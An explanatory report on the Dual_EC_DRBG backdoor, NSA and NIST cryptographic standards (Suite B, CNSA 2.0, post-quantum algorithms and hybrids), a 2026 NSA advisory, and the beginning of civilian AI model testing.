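3. Multiply each candidate by *d*. For the right one, *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, and the first coordinate of *sP* is the generator's next state.
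4. Use each candidate state to compute the next output, and keep the one that matches what the generator really produced.
5. Compute every later state and output, including any secret keys.

The third step also works with ordinary numbers. Suppose *Q* = 3, *d* = 5 and *P* = 15, and we keep only remainders after division by 101. If the state *s* is 7, then *sQ* is 21. Multiplying 21 by 5 gives 105, which leaves 4. *sP* is 7 × 15, which is also 105, so it leaves the same remainder. Anyone could find the state here by dividing 21 by 3, but nobody can do that division on an elliptic curve, so only someone with *d* can get from *sQ* to *sP*.

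Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, tested the attack with their own *Q*, for which they knew the secret number. They reported in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* that 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the state in every experiment. They suggested discarding about half of each block instead of 16 bits. This would leave an attacker with about 2¹²⁸ candidates, too many to try even with *d*.

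Some number *d* exists for any choice of *P* and *Q* because of the way the curve works, so what matters is whether anybody knows it. Calculating *d* from the two points is as hard as breaking elliptic curve cryptography itself, but the person who picks the points can easily obtain it. That person can also prove that they don't know *d*, for instance by generating *Q* from a public seed with a scrambling formula. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who worked on the standard, noted in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015) that NIST's own documents contained a method for doing this.

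### The warnings and the withdrawal

NIST and the NSA first worked together on Dual_EC_DRBG in X9, a committee that writes standards for American banks and does not make its drafts public. The algorithm entered X9's draft in 2003. That year the United States also objected to an entire draft on random numbers from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved. It sent ISO a 153-page replacement that included Dual_EC_DRBG, and ISO published a standard with the algorithm in 2005.

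In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, where *Q* came from. Johnson answered that it was in essence "the public key for some random private key." Johnson added that the NSA had rejected a safer way of generating it, and said, "I was not allowed to publicly discuss it." Kelsey later wrote about not understanding at the time why this mattered. In notes on an early draft, Kelsey had marked the passage on this kind of generator as "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from "one of the NSA guys."

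Others did understand. Two employees of Certicom, a company that held patents on elliptic curve methods, had found the trapdoor by January 2005 and filed for a patent that described both an "escrow key" and a way to avoid one. Ferguson raised the problem with X9 the same year, according to Bernstein and colleagues. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for validation. It thought other users could reasonably generate their own points.

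NIST took up that suggestion but made it nearly useless. It added instructions for generating new points, but advised people to use the originals and required the originals in any product submitted for validation. Kelsey wrote in his December 2013 slides, *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, that NIST knew of nobody who had used the option.

In early 2006, Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, identified a separate problem by showing that the output was biased, and two researchers in Eindhoven soon improved on his result. NIST could have fixed the bias by discarding more bits of each block. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST agreed and published the standard in June. Discarding more bits would also have closed the trapdoor, and Felten thought this might be why the NSA argued against it.

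NIST's March 2007 revision of the algorithm made the trapdoor more useful. The 2006 version let software mix fresh data, such as the time, into the state before each request, so an eavesdropper who had seen only one block could lose track of the state. The revision added an extra update at the end of each request, which meant the eavesdropper needed only to guess the fresh data to keep track. The official purpose was to protect earlier output if someone stole the current state. That is a legitimate aim, but Bernstein and colleagues pointed out that a simpler change would have achieved it without helping an eavesdropper.

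Shumow and Ferguson made the trapdoor widely known that August in a short talk at the Crypto conference. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting it. In *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, published that November, Schneier (2007) advised people not to use the algorithm "under any circumstances." NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret number and left the standard as it was.

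Most academic cryptographers then forgot about Dual_EC_DRBG, but companies kept building it into products. NIST eventually validated more than 50 products that included it, and it was the default generator in BSAFE, a widely sold software library from RSA Security. On September 5, 2013, *The New York Times*, ProPublica and *The Guardian* reported on the Snowden documents about the NSA's efforts to weaken encryption. Within days, NIST advised everyone to stop using the algorithm. RSA Security gave its customers the same advice on September 19, according to *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013). NIST removed the algorithm from its draft standard in April 2014 and from the final standard in 2015.

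### What is proved and what rests on leaked documents

Anyone who holds *d* can provably predict the generator's output, and experiments have confirmed that this works on real products. Bernstein and other researchers replaced the points in four software libraries with points for which they knew *d*, then attacked TLS, the protocol that encrypts web pages. With 16 processors, they took under three seconds to break a connection that used one version of BSAFE, and one to three hours to break connections that used Microsoft's library. In May 2014, a month after the researchers posted their results, Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's information assurance branch, told a conference that nobody had managed this in real life.

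There is also good evidence that someone at the NSA once held *d*. NIST has confirmed that the points came from the agency. If Johnson's email is accurate, whoever made *Q* started from a private key, and anyone with that key can easily compute *d*. The agency could in theory have destroyed the key straight away.

The evidence that the NSA meant to keep and use it comes mainly from the leaked documents. The *Times* reported that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the agency engineered the weakness, and that it privately called its campaign at the international standards body "a challenge in finesse." Lipner cautioned in 2014 that he knew of no confirmation of the allegations. Felten, who had read the same material from NIST, thought a deliberate trapdoor "highly likely," and Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, was almost certain there was one.

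George, giving the NSA's side, said that the agency wanted the algorithm in the standard for its own use, that nobody else would choose something so slow and ugly, and that others were free to use different points. But validated products could not use different points. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made the algorithm the default in BSAFE. The NSA would have had no reason to pay for this if it expected nobody else to use the algorithm. Still, nobody has published *d* or shown publicly that the NSA used it, so the deliberate trapdoor is a very strong inference but not proven.

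### Why outsiders could not tell the two cases apart

Secret advice from the NSA probably helped to strengthen the tables in DES, and it almost certainly weakened Dual_EC_DRBG. Both times, a cryptographer outside government saw a public algorithm with unexplained numbers that an intelligence agency had been involved in choosing. Neither trusting nor distrusting the NSA would have led to the right judgment about both the DES tables and Dual_EC_DRBG's *P* and *Q*.

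Academics learned the truth about the tables more than a decade after NIST adopted DES, when they rediscovered the attack that IBM had kept secret. A leak settled the question about *P* and *Q*. Research alone would probably never have settled it, because nobody can calculate *d* from *P* and *Q*.

The secrecy was easier to justify for DES, because IBM could not have explained the tables without revealing a powerful method of attack. For Dual_EC_DRBG, the NSA could have generated *Q* from a public seed without giving anything away, and Lipner saw "no clear justification" for keeping the process secret. NIST could therefore have avoided having to judge the NSA's honesty by insisting on a *Q* that nobody could have rigged, and dropping the algorithm if the NSA refused.

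The two weaknesses also differed in who could exploit them. Anyone with enough computers could search for a 56-bit DES key, but only someone who had *d* could use the trapdoor. The NSA may have thought this made the trapdoor safe for Americans. Rivest pointed out that this safety depended on the agency keeping *d* secret, and the Snowden leak showed that the agency sometimes loses secrets.

### The 2014 review

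In February 2014 NIST's director, Patrick Gallagher, asked the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology to review how the agency develops cryptographic standards. The committee recruited seven experts, who held two teleconferences and a full-day meeting and each wrote a separate report.

NIST's staff told the experts that they had asked, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" when they should have asked whether a standard should include an algorithm that could have one. They blamed misplaced trust in the NSA, poor records, and a closed group of editors who dismissed outside criticism. Felten concluded that either the bias or the possible trapdoor should have disqualified the algorithm, and that NIST had deferred to the NSA on both.

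The experts worked mostly from NIST's summaries because lawyers had not yet cleared many of the original documents. The NSA sent nobody to the full-day meeting. Preneel found NIST negligent but lacked the information to decide whether it had been complicit. Felten believed that NIST had acted in good faith.

The committee adopted its report on July 14. Under its rule, NIST must be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it, using either its own staff or outside cryptographers. NIST had always had the legal power to reject Dual_EC_DRBG. It lacked the expertise to assess the algorithm by itself, but outsiders had found and reported both flaws, and NIST still deferred to the NSA. Hiring more mathematicians would therefore solve only part of the problem, since managers also have to be willing to refuse the NSA.

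The experts disagreed about how much distance NIST needed from the NSA. Lipner thought it would be shortsighted to stop asking the agency for advice, and cited DES as an example of how valuable that advice could be. Preneel wanted Congress to end NIST's duty to coordinate with the NSA. Rivest proposed a team of about 40 cryptographers, and said NIST should ask the NSA to disclose any weaknesses it knew of in existing standards. If the NSA refused, he said, NIST should plan to replace every standard that had significant NSA input and lacked a proof of security.

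Felten's report also quotes the clause of the 2010 memorandum that replaced III.7 of the 1989 version. Under the new clause, the Technical Working Group still had to review civilian techniques for consistency with national security before NIST disclosed them, but there was no 60-day period, no appeal to the two secretaries and no freeze.

NIST put another $6 million into cryptography and related security work in fiscal year 2015, set up an appeals process for complaints about procedure, and promised to revise the memorandum. It also said it would respond publicly to every public comment and would not standardize an algorithm from the NSA without public analysis. Hiring began slowly. In October 2014, *NIST Cryptographic Standards Program* (Romine, 2014) listed only one new employee, one guest researcher and one faculty appointment. Kelsey told a conference in 2015 that the new procedures "might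 help, but mostly they're not enough" to prevent another Dual_EC_DRBG. Kelsey thought NIST also needed more experts of its own, a different culture and a recognition that well-funded attackers, including insiders, would try to weaken its standards.

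## Suite B and the CNSA suites: the NSA's own lists of public algorithms

NIST could have refused Dual_EC_DRBG because it has the final say on civilian standards. The NSA has the final say for national security systems, which hold classified information or serve intelligence, military command or weapons. It once protected nearly all of them with secret ciphers of its own. Since 2003 it has also approved some of the public algorithms in NIST's standards. Its current list is the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0, or CNSA 2.0.

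### Where the NSA gets its authority

In July 1990 President George H. W. Bush signed National Security Directive 42, which replaced NSDD-145 but kept its basic structure. An interagency committee writes policy, the Secretary of Defense carries it out, and the director of the NSA acts as National Manager. The National Manager kept the power to "review and approve all standards," but the directive limited that power to national security systems. The committee was renamed the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) in 2001.

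The category is still large. According to *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026), it includes most of the systems that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies run, including GPS, industrial control systems and NIPRNet, the department's network for unclassified work. Stern leads the NSA's move to quantum-resistant algorithms. On this view, a payroll program can fall under NIST's rules even if the network that carries its data falls under the NSA's.

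The NSA exercises its authority over cryptography for national security systems through CNSS Policy 15, which lists the public algorithms that commercial products may use to protect those systems. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) issues the policy, and the NSA supplies its technical content. According to the NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024), the agency selected the algorithms from those NIST had chosen, and nobody may use a product with other algorithms on these systems without specific written guidance from the NSA.

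President Biden strengthened the National Manager's position with National Security Memorandum 8 in January 2022. It required agencies to report to the NSA any encryption on their national security systems that didn't comply with the approved lists, along with a plan for replacing it. Until then, the NSA had little idea which agencies were ignoring its rules. The memorandum also let the National Manager issue binding directives to the agencies that run these systems, much as the Department of Homeland Security could already do for civilian ones. A later revision of Policy 15 revoked eight years of waivers, so some agencies had to modernize equipment that they had been allowed to leave alone. NIST has no comparable power to enforce its standards on civilian agencies.

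### From secret ciphers to public ones

The NSA calls its secret algorithms Suite A. A device that contains one is a controlled item, which its owner has to lock up and account for. This is tolerable for a missile or a satellite, but it works badly for an army that wants to talk securely to an allied battalion or a local police force, because the NSA may not want to give them the cipher.

NIST provided an alternative in 2001, when it published the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) as FIPS 197. Two Belgian cryptographers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, had designed the cipher and entered it in a public competition against 14 others. Cryptographers around the world spent two years trying to break the entries before NIST chose a winner. In June 2003 CNSS issued the first version of Policy 15, which allowed AES for classified information. Data up to the Secret level could use any AES key length,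 while Top Secret data needed 192 or 256 bits. The NSA still had to certify each product, because a badly built device may protect very little even if its cipher is sound.

AES encrypts data under a key that both ends already share. In February 2005 the NSA announced Suite B, which added public methods for agreeing on that key, for signing and for hashing. Key agreement and signing used elliptic curves called P-256 and P-384, after the size in bits of the numbers involved. The number of steps in the best known attack on such a curve is roughly the square root of the number of points on it. P-256 has about 2²⁵⁶ points, so attacking it takes about 2¹²⁸ steps.

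Attackers have faster methods against RSA than against elliptic curves, so RSA needs much longer keys. NIST rates 3,072-bit RSA as about equal in strength to P-256, and 7,680-bit RSA to P-384. Short keys suit radios and smart cards, and the NSA left RSA out of Suite B. In 2003 it had paid $25 million to license 26 elliptic curve patents from Certicom, whose employees later noticed the trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG.

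### The 2015 announcement

Many suppliers were slow to adopt elliptic curves. In August 2015 the NSA advised those that had not yet switched not to spend much money on doing so, and to prepare instead for algorithms that could withstand a quantum computer.

Quantum computers can do a few kinds of calculation much faster than ordinary computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found that a large enough quantum computer could break RSA, and his method also works on elliptic-curve cryptography. Nobody has built one that large, but a spy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once somebody does. Some military secrets must be kept for decades, so they could still be sensitive by then.

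Until the new algorithms were ready, the NSA offered an interim list, later known as CNSA 1.0. It dropped P-256 and AES-128 and brought back RSA, with keys of at least 3,072 bits.

This puzzled cryptographers, because P-256 and 3,072-bit RSA have about the same rated strength against ordinary computers, and a large quantum computer would break both. In *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (2015), Neal Koblitz, a co-inventor of elliptic curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes weighed the explanations then circulating.

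The simplest explanation was that the NSA was thinking mainly of government users. An agency that had put off buying elliptic curve equipment could keep RSA for a few more years and pay for one upgrade instead of two. This explains the advice about money and the return of RSA, but not why the NSA dropped P-256, since some customers had already bought equipment that used it.

The NSA may have expected early quantum computers to break elliptic curves before RSA, because longer keys take more qubits to break and RSA keys are longer. In 2017 researchers at Microsoft estimated that breaking P-256 would take 2,330 error-free qubits and breaking 3,072-bit RSA would take 6,146. But the NSA kept P-384, even though breaking it would take only 3,484.

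Others suspected that the agency had found a new way to attack elliptic curves with ordinary computers. Koblitz and Menezes doubted it, because a major breakthrough would probably also threaten P-384, which the NSA still approved for Top Secret data. A smaller advance could conceivably threaten only P-256. If the number of steps in an attack were the cube root of the number of points on the curve, instead of the square root, breaking P-256 would take about 2⁸⁵ steps, while breaking P-384 would still take 2¹²⁸. But nobody outside the agency knew of such an attack.

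Koblitz and Menezes also considered whether the NSA could already break the post-quantum algorithms and wanted people to adopt them quickly, whether it hoped to make Russia and China waste money, and whether it wanted to distance itself from elliptic curves after the embarrassment of Dual_EC_DRBG. They did not settle on one answer. Later events best support the explanation about government users, because the NSA did what it had announced and required post-quantum algorithms for its own customers. That requirement is also some evidence against the idea that the NSA was luring everyone else toward algorithms it could break.

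### The NSA and NIST's post-quantum competition

NIST opened another public competition in 2016 and received 82 entries. In July 2022 it chose Kyber for agreeing on keys and Dilithium as its main signature method. It published the final versions in August 2024 as ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

Both depend on equations that contain small errors. Suppose somebody has two secret numbers, 2 and 5. Three times the first plus four times the second is 26, but they publish the answer as 27. If the published answers were exact, anyone could work out the two secrets from two such equations. With hundreds of secret numbers and a small unknown error in every answer, nobody has found a practical way to recover them on any kind of computer. Mathematicians can restate the problem as a search in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, so people call this lattice cryptography.

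The NSA did not enter an algorithm in NIST's post-quantum competition. Its mathematicians tried to break the candidates, and Rob Joyce, then the agency's director of cybersecurity, told Bloomberg in 2022 that "there are no backdoors." Joyce also said that the agency had its own classified quantum-resistant algorithms, which are successors to Suite A.

Much of what the public knows about the NSA's other contacts with NIST comes from Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who sued NIST for its records. His lawsuit produced the records about the post-quantum team's mailing list and its meetings with the NSA. They show that the NSA had access to the team from before the competition opened, but they don't show what it advised about any particular candidate. Bernstein had an interest in the result because he had helped design several entries, including one that lost to Kyber.

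In 2023 Bernstein accused NIST of overstating the strength of Kyber-512, the smallest version, by multiplying two amounts of work in an attack that it should have added. Dustin Moody, who ran the project, told *New Scientist* that NIST disagreed and that the question had no certain scientific answer. Even if Bernstein was right, the error would mean that Kyber-512 has a smaller margin of safety than NIST claimed, not that it contains a trapdoor.

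A trapdoor like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG, which depended on fixed points, would be hard to fit into ML-KEM because the coefficients in ML-KEM's equations aren't fixed. A computer generates new ones each time it makes a key, by putting a random seed through a public hash function. Williams (2025), in *NSA up to their old tricks*, an email to a cryptography mailing list, pointed out that Bernstein doesn't allege that ML-KEM has a backdoor or is weak, only that it might be weak.

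### How the lists differ

The NSA announced CNSA 2.0 in September 2022, two months after NIST named its winners. The table compares it with its predecessors and with the wider range of algorithms that NIST approves.

| Purpose | Suite B (2005) | CNSA 1.0 (2015) | CNSA 2.0 (2022) | NIST's wider menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting data | AES-128 up to Secret, AES-256 for Top Secret | AES-256 | AES-256 | AES-128, 192 or 256 |
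| Agreeing on a key | P-256 or P-384 | P-384; RSA or Diffie-Hellman of at least 3,072 bits | ML-KEM-1024 | ML-KEM-512, 768 or 1024; older methods including P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA |
| Signing | P-256 or P-384 | P-384; RSA of at least 3,072 bits | ML-DSA-87 | ML-DSA-44, 65 or 87; SLH-DSA; older methods including P-256, EdDSA and 2,048-bit RSA |
| Signing software and firmware | As above | As above | ML-DSA-87, LMS or XMSS | As above, plus LMS, XMSS and their multi-tree versions |
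| Hashing | SHA-256 or SHA-384 | SHA-384 | SHA-384 or SHA-512; SHA-3 inside hardware only | The SHA-2 and SHA-3 families |

#### One strength for all data

Suite B had weaker options for Secret data and stronger ones for Top Secret. CNSA 2.0 has the same requirements for every level of classification and for unclassified military systems. The NSA explained that these systems often need long-term protection against well-resourced adversaries, possibly in wartime. Having one level also prevents engineers from accidentally choosing the weaker setting.

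This is why the NSA accepts only ML-KEM-1024. The three versions of ML-KEM use secrets made of two, three or four blocks of 256 numbers, which gives the 512, 768 and 1,024 in their names. NIST intended them to be about as hard to break as AES-128, AES-192 and AES-256, respectively. ML-KEM-1024 therefore matches AES-256, the only version of AES on the NSA's list. It also uses more bandwidth, since its public key takes up 1,568 bytes, compared with 1,184 for ML-KEM-768 and 800 for ML-KEM-512. ML-DSA-87 is likewise the largest of the three versions of ML-DSA.

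NIST has to serve a wider range of users. A cheap sensor that sends a temperature reading every minute may not have room for the largest keys, and its readings don't need to stay secret for decades. NIST has standardized Ascon, a family of lightweight ciphers, for such devices. The NSA does not plan to adopt it, because Ascon's security target is well below that of AES-256.

#### Fewer choices

The NSA explained most of its exclusions by saying that two devices can communicate securely only if they share an algorithm, and that every extra option requires more testing. It allows SHA-3, NIST's newer family of hash functions, only for a few narrow uses, such as a device checking its own software at startup. Elsewhere it considers the older SHA-2 family strong enough, and practically every commercial product already supports SHA-2.

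The agency has other objections to FN-DSA, another lattice signature method that NIST selected in 2022. It agreed with NIST that programmers are more likely to make dangerous mistakes with FN-DSA than with ML-DSA.

NIST standardized SLH-DSA in 2024 partly as a backup, because its security depends only on hash functions and would hold even if lattice cryptography were broken. Its signatures are large and slow to make. The NSA does not approve it for any use in national security systems and gave no reason specific to the algorithm. Ivezic (2024), a security consultant, contrasted this in *NSA Updates CNSA 2.0 Guidance After NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Standards* with Germany's information security agency, the BSI, which recommends SLH-DSA as a conservative fallback. Ivezic thought the NSA's short list was right for an organization managing thousands of systems, though it gives up some protection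 against unexpected mathematical advances.

The NSA does have some insurance for firmware, the software built into a device, because LMS and XMSS also depend only on hash functions. A signer using them must keep track of which one-time keys it has used and never use one twice. This is practical for a manufacturer that signs a few updates a year in a secure room, but not for a busy web server. The NSA wanted manufacturers to start with firmware because the part of a device that checks signatures often can't be changed after the device leaves the factory.

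CNSA 2.0 has no such fallback for agreeing on keys. If someone found a practical attack on ML-KEM, the list would contain no other public method for two strangers to set up a secure connection. In March 2025, NIST chose a backup called HQC, which is based on different mathematics. But the NSA wrote in 2024 that it did not plan to add later post-quantum standards, and in slides from March 2026, Stern likewise anticipated no major revisions.

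### A router for two buyers

Suppose a company makes a router that sets up encrypted links between offices. The company wants to sell one to a civilian agency that pays disability benefits and another to an air base for use on NIPRNet. Neither router will carry classified information.

The benefits agency needs a router whose cryptography NIST has validated under FIPS 140. Within that limit, it could set up its links with P-256 now or ML-KEM-768 later, encrypt its files with AES-128, and accept firmware updates that the company has signed with P-256. The agency must also plan its move to post-quantum algorithms under Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed in June 2026, but it can still choose among NIST's parameters.

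The air base has to follow Policy 15. The NSA (2026) has reminded suppliers that from 2027 all new commercial national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms. For this router, that means ML-KEM-1024, ML-DSA-87, AES-256 and SHA-384 or SHA-512, with LMS or XMSS as an option for the firmware.

The base also needs two approvals for the router. The router's cryptography generally has to pass NIST's validation, as it does for the civilian buyer. The whole product then has to meet published requirements under the National Information Assurance Partnership, a testing program that the NSA manages. So the NSA relies on NIST's testing as well as NIST's algorithms, and a delay at NIST holds up military purchases.

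The air base still uses an older algorithm for now because of a limit on message size. Many routers set up links with a protocol called IKEv2, whose opening messages are unencrypted and must be small. ML-KEM-1024's public key is larger than a typical internet packet, which holds about 1,500 bytes. The NSA's solution is for the routers to agree on a first key with a CNSA 1.0 method such as P-384 and use it to encrypt the connection. They then exchange the larger ML-KEM-1024 messages over that connection to strengthen the key.

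The company could sell both customers the same router, since NIST approves every algorithm on the NSA's list. But the NSA would reject a router that offered only ML-KEM-768, so a company that wants both contracts has good reason to design for the stricter buyer. The NSA's purchasing rules can therefore determine which features appear in the router at the benefits office, even though the NSA wrote that it was not dictating algorithms to anyone outside national security systems, which is legally true.

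The company may still have to include other algorithms so that the civilian agency can connect to the rest of the world. The air base would then have to switch them off, since the NSA wants mature products configured to accept only CNSA 2.0 algorithms.

If the base later wanted to send classified data over commercial equipment, it would need to use another NSA program, Commercial Solutions for Classified. The program requires an approved design and registration with the NSA. The design normally puts one layer of encryption inside another, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data.

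### The dispute over hybrids

A hybrid combines an old algorithm with a new one. In the most common kind, two computers agree on one secret number using an elliptic curve and another using ML-KEM, then derive the final key from both. An eavesdropper has to recover both numbers to get the key.

The elliptic curve half does nothing against a large quantum computer, but it protects secrets if someone breaks ML-KEM with an ordinary computer before large quantum computers exist. In July 2022 two Belgian researchers broke SIKE in this way, just after NIST had advanced it to a fourth round of its competition. They broke one version in about an hour on a single processor core. Combining SIKE with an elliptic curve would still have kept secrets safe from ordinary computers, which SIKE alone could no longer do.

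The NSA has confidence in ML-KEM-1024 and does not require hybrids, which combine it with an older algorithm, for security. It argued that combining algorithms makes software more complicated, and that security products fail more often from programming and configuration mistakes than from broken mathematics. Both ends also have to support the same combination, and everyone will eventually have to make a second transition to remove the older algorithm. The agency allowed hybrids where product availability or compatibility required them, as with IKEv2.

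The risk of mistakes is also an argument for hybrids, because ML-KEM is new and programmers have used elliptic curves for decades. In 2023 researchers found that several implementations of Kyber leaked information about the secret key through small differences in how long a division took. An attacker who exploited this against a hybrid would still have had to break the elliptic curve. For ordinary web connections, the critics have the stronger argument, since the extra code is more likely to protect against a fatal flaw than to introduce one. Large companies have already written, tested and deployed the hybrid code, so much of the work that worried the NSA is done.

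The argument has been fiercest at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the protocols computers use to communicate online. *RFC 10024*, by Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, defines three hybrids for TLS, the protocol at issue, which protects web pages. The most widely used, X25519MLKEM768, combines ML-KEM-768 with a popular 256-bit curve that appears on none of the NSA's lists. The other two combine P-256 with ML-KEM-768 and P-384 with ML-KEM-1024. Supporters of hybrids also disagreed among themselves. The IESG, which approves the IETF's standards, noted that participants could not agree on which of the three to mark as recommended.

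A separate IETF draft describes how to use ML-KEM by itself in TLS, which is what CNSA 2.0 would normally call for. Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, urged people to oppose the draft when the working group asked for final comments that July. Lee argued that a hybrid adds only 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing time, and that ML-KEM alone is "strictly worse by every measure." The figures are persuasive, since 32 bytes is under 3 percent of the size of an ML-KEM-768 key. But "every measure" is an overstatement, because removing the old algorithm from a hybrid later would take work.

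Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, replied that the document would be informational and that the IETF would not mark the option as recommended. It would only give a stable description to people who had already decided to use ML-KEM alone, because their products might not work together without one. Critics fear that even a document with no recommendation will look like an endorsement, and that companies building for the military will then offer the same option to everyone.

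The most serious accusation comes from Bernstein, who wrote in remarks quoted in Slashdot's *Cryptologist DJB Criticizes Push to Finalize Non-Hybrid Security for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025) that the NSA uses stronger cryptography for the data it cares about while "spending money to promote a market for weakened cryptography." Bernstein compared this to the agency's earlier support for 512-bit RSA and Dual_EC_DRBG, and complained that the IETF had not properly handled the objections to the draft.

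The first half of the charge has some support. The NSA has separate guidance for what it calls high-grade equipment, so CNSA 2.0 does not cover its most sensitive systems. Its program for classified data on commercial equipment also uses two layers, which seems inconsistent with its argument that a second algorithm adds needless complexity. The NSA could answer that the layers are separate products, which protect against each other's bugs without making either more complicated.

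The second half is weaker, because the NSA requires ML-KEM-1024 for many American military systems. If it knew of a practical attack, it would be betting that no other country could find it. Any country with good enough mathematicians could find and exploit a mathematical weakness in lattices, unlike the trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG.

One can favor hybrids without believing any of this about the NSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, looked at the question in November 2026, after the AI company Anthropic reported a theoretical attack, far too slow to use, on the kind of lattices behind ML-KEM. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) advised people to keep moving to the new standards and to choose the highest security level each application can support, as the NSA does. It also encouraged hybrids built on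 different kinds of mathematics and, contrary to the NSA's preference for a short list, urged NIST to standardize more alternatives even if they were less efficient.

### The advisory of December 2026

On December 2, two days after CIRG published its assessment, the NSA (2026) advised the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some cryptographic systems in current use, but it did not name the systems. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat."

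The advisory recommended that operators list the cryptography they use, switch off weaker options in TLS, set up new certificate authorities, replace certificates and sign software again, update firmware, and closely watch whatever they can't fix. A certificate authority is an organization that uses digital signatures to vouch for the identity of other computers.

Certificates take up much of the list because signatures are harder to replace gradually than encryption. Stern had worked this out for a network in which 99 percent of devices have been upgraded. Both ends of a random connection are then ready about 98 percent of the time (0.99 × 0.99), and those conversations are safe. But as long as the network trusts old credentials for the last 1 percent, an attacker who can forge one can pose as another device, which endangers everybody on the network.

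#### What the NSA may have been warning about

The NSA told operators to look especially for algorithms outside CNSA 1.0 and 2.0. Its examples included elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, and EdDSA, a signature method that usually uses a 256-bit curve. For systems that could not yet move to ML-DSA, it accepted P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, or 2,048-bit RSA in certain old systems.

The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda took this as a coded warning, concluding in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves "are likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought." If he is right, the consequences would be very wide, because these curves protect most web connections.

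The list of examples is weaker evidence than Valsorda suggested. The NSA dropped P-256 in 2015 and had never approved EdDSA, so a list of everything outside CNSA 1.0 and 2.0 would look much the same with or without a new attack. Matishak and Martin (2026) also noted in *Feds* that the guidance does not describe any of these algorithms as broken or weakened.

The NSA's treatment of RSA is more suggestive. By NIST's ratings, 2,048-bit RSA is weaker than P-256, yet the NSA tolerates it in some cases where it doesn't mention P-256. That could mean the agency has lost confidence in the smaller curves, or just that some old hardware can check only 2,048-bit RSA signatures. Koblitz and Menezes had puzzled over a similar choice eleven years earlier, when the NSA kept RSA but dropped a curve of equal or greater strength, and no announced discovery explained why. Valsorda's reading is plausible but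 unproven, and the NSA has not given the brief explanation that would settle the matter.

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, connected the advisory to Anthropic's work on lattices instead. This fits the advisory less well, because the NSA referred to several companies and left ML-KEM and ML-DSA unchanged. It also told people to adopt them faster, which would be strange advice if they were the algorithms in doubt.

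#### A concession on hybrids

The advisory told operators who needed a hybrid to configure it according to RFC 10024. Valsorda read this as the NSA permitting X25519MLKEM768, "against all its previous recommendations," because it was the most widely available option. The advisory does not quite say this, since RFC 10024 also contains a hybrid of P-384 and ML-KEM-1024, both of which the NSA had already approved. X25519MLKEM768 uses a curve of the kind that operators were supposed to look for, and CNSA 2.0 excludes ML-KEM-768. The NSA had also accepted in 2024 that compatibility might require hybrids. The advisory is still a real change of emphasis, because the agency now points people to a standard it had treated as a complication.

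The events of that week made hybrids look more useful. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, X25519 is a poor backup for ML-KEM, but ML-KEM would still protect users after the curve was broken. Someone who doubted both lattices and small curves would want a hybrid that uses P-384.

#### Advice beyond the NSA's territory

The NSA wrote its advisory for national security systems, but commercial products use the same algorithms. According to Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, responded the same day with a statement supporting a faster switch. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare."

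NIST, which approves P-256 for civilian agencies, did not sign the joint statement. The benefits agency with the new router could therefore read that the NSA wanted military networks to find and replace an algorithm that NIST still allowed civilian agencies to use. No rule required the agency to act, and without a public explanation to evaluate, it could only decide whether to act based on how far it trusted the NSA.

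Even buyers who wanted to act at once would have had trouble. The R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) pointed out that some of the "immediate" steps would take months or years, and that an operator can't issue new certificates before setting up the authority that signs them. It also warned that people might install algorithms on equipment that couldn't handle them and cause outages. As of September, only 16 post-quantum implementations had the FIPS 140-3 certification that civilian and military buyers generally need. Even when the NSA tells its customers to hurry, they still have to wait for NIST to validate products they can buy.

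## Civilian-led testing of frontier AI, 2024 to May 2026

In 2024 NIST and the NSA began to share the work of testing AI models for dangers to national security. NIST led the work through a new unit, the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The NSA supplied experts and had orders to prepare classified tests of its own. NIST kept the lead through a change of president and a change of the unit's name, until Executive Order 14409 altered the arrangement in June 2026.

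The U.S. AI Safety Institute grew out of an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. On August 29, 2024, it announced its first agreements with AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements provided for access to each company's major new models before and after release.

### What a pre-deployment test involves

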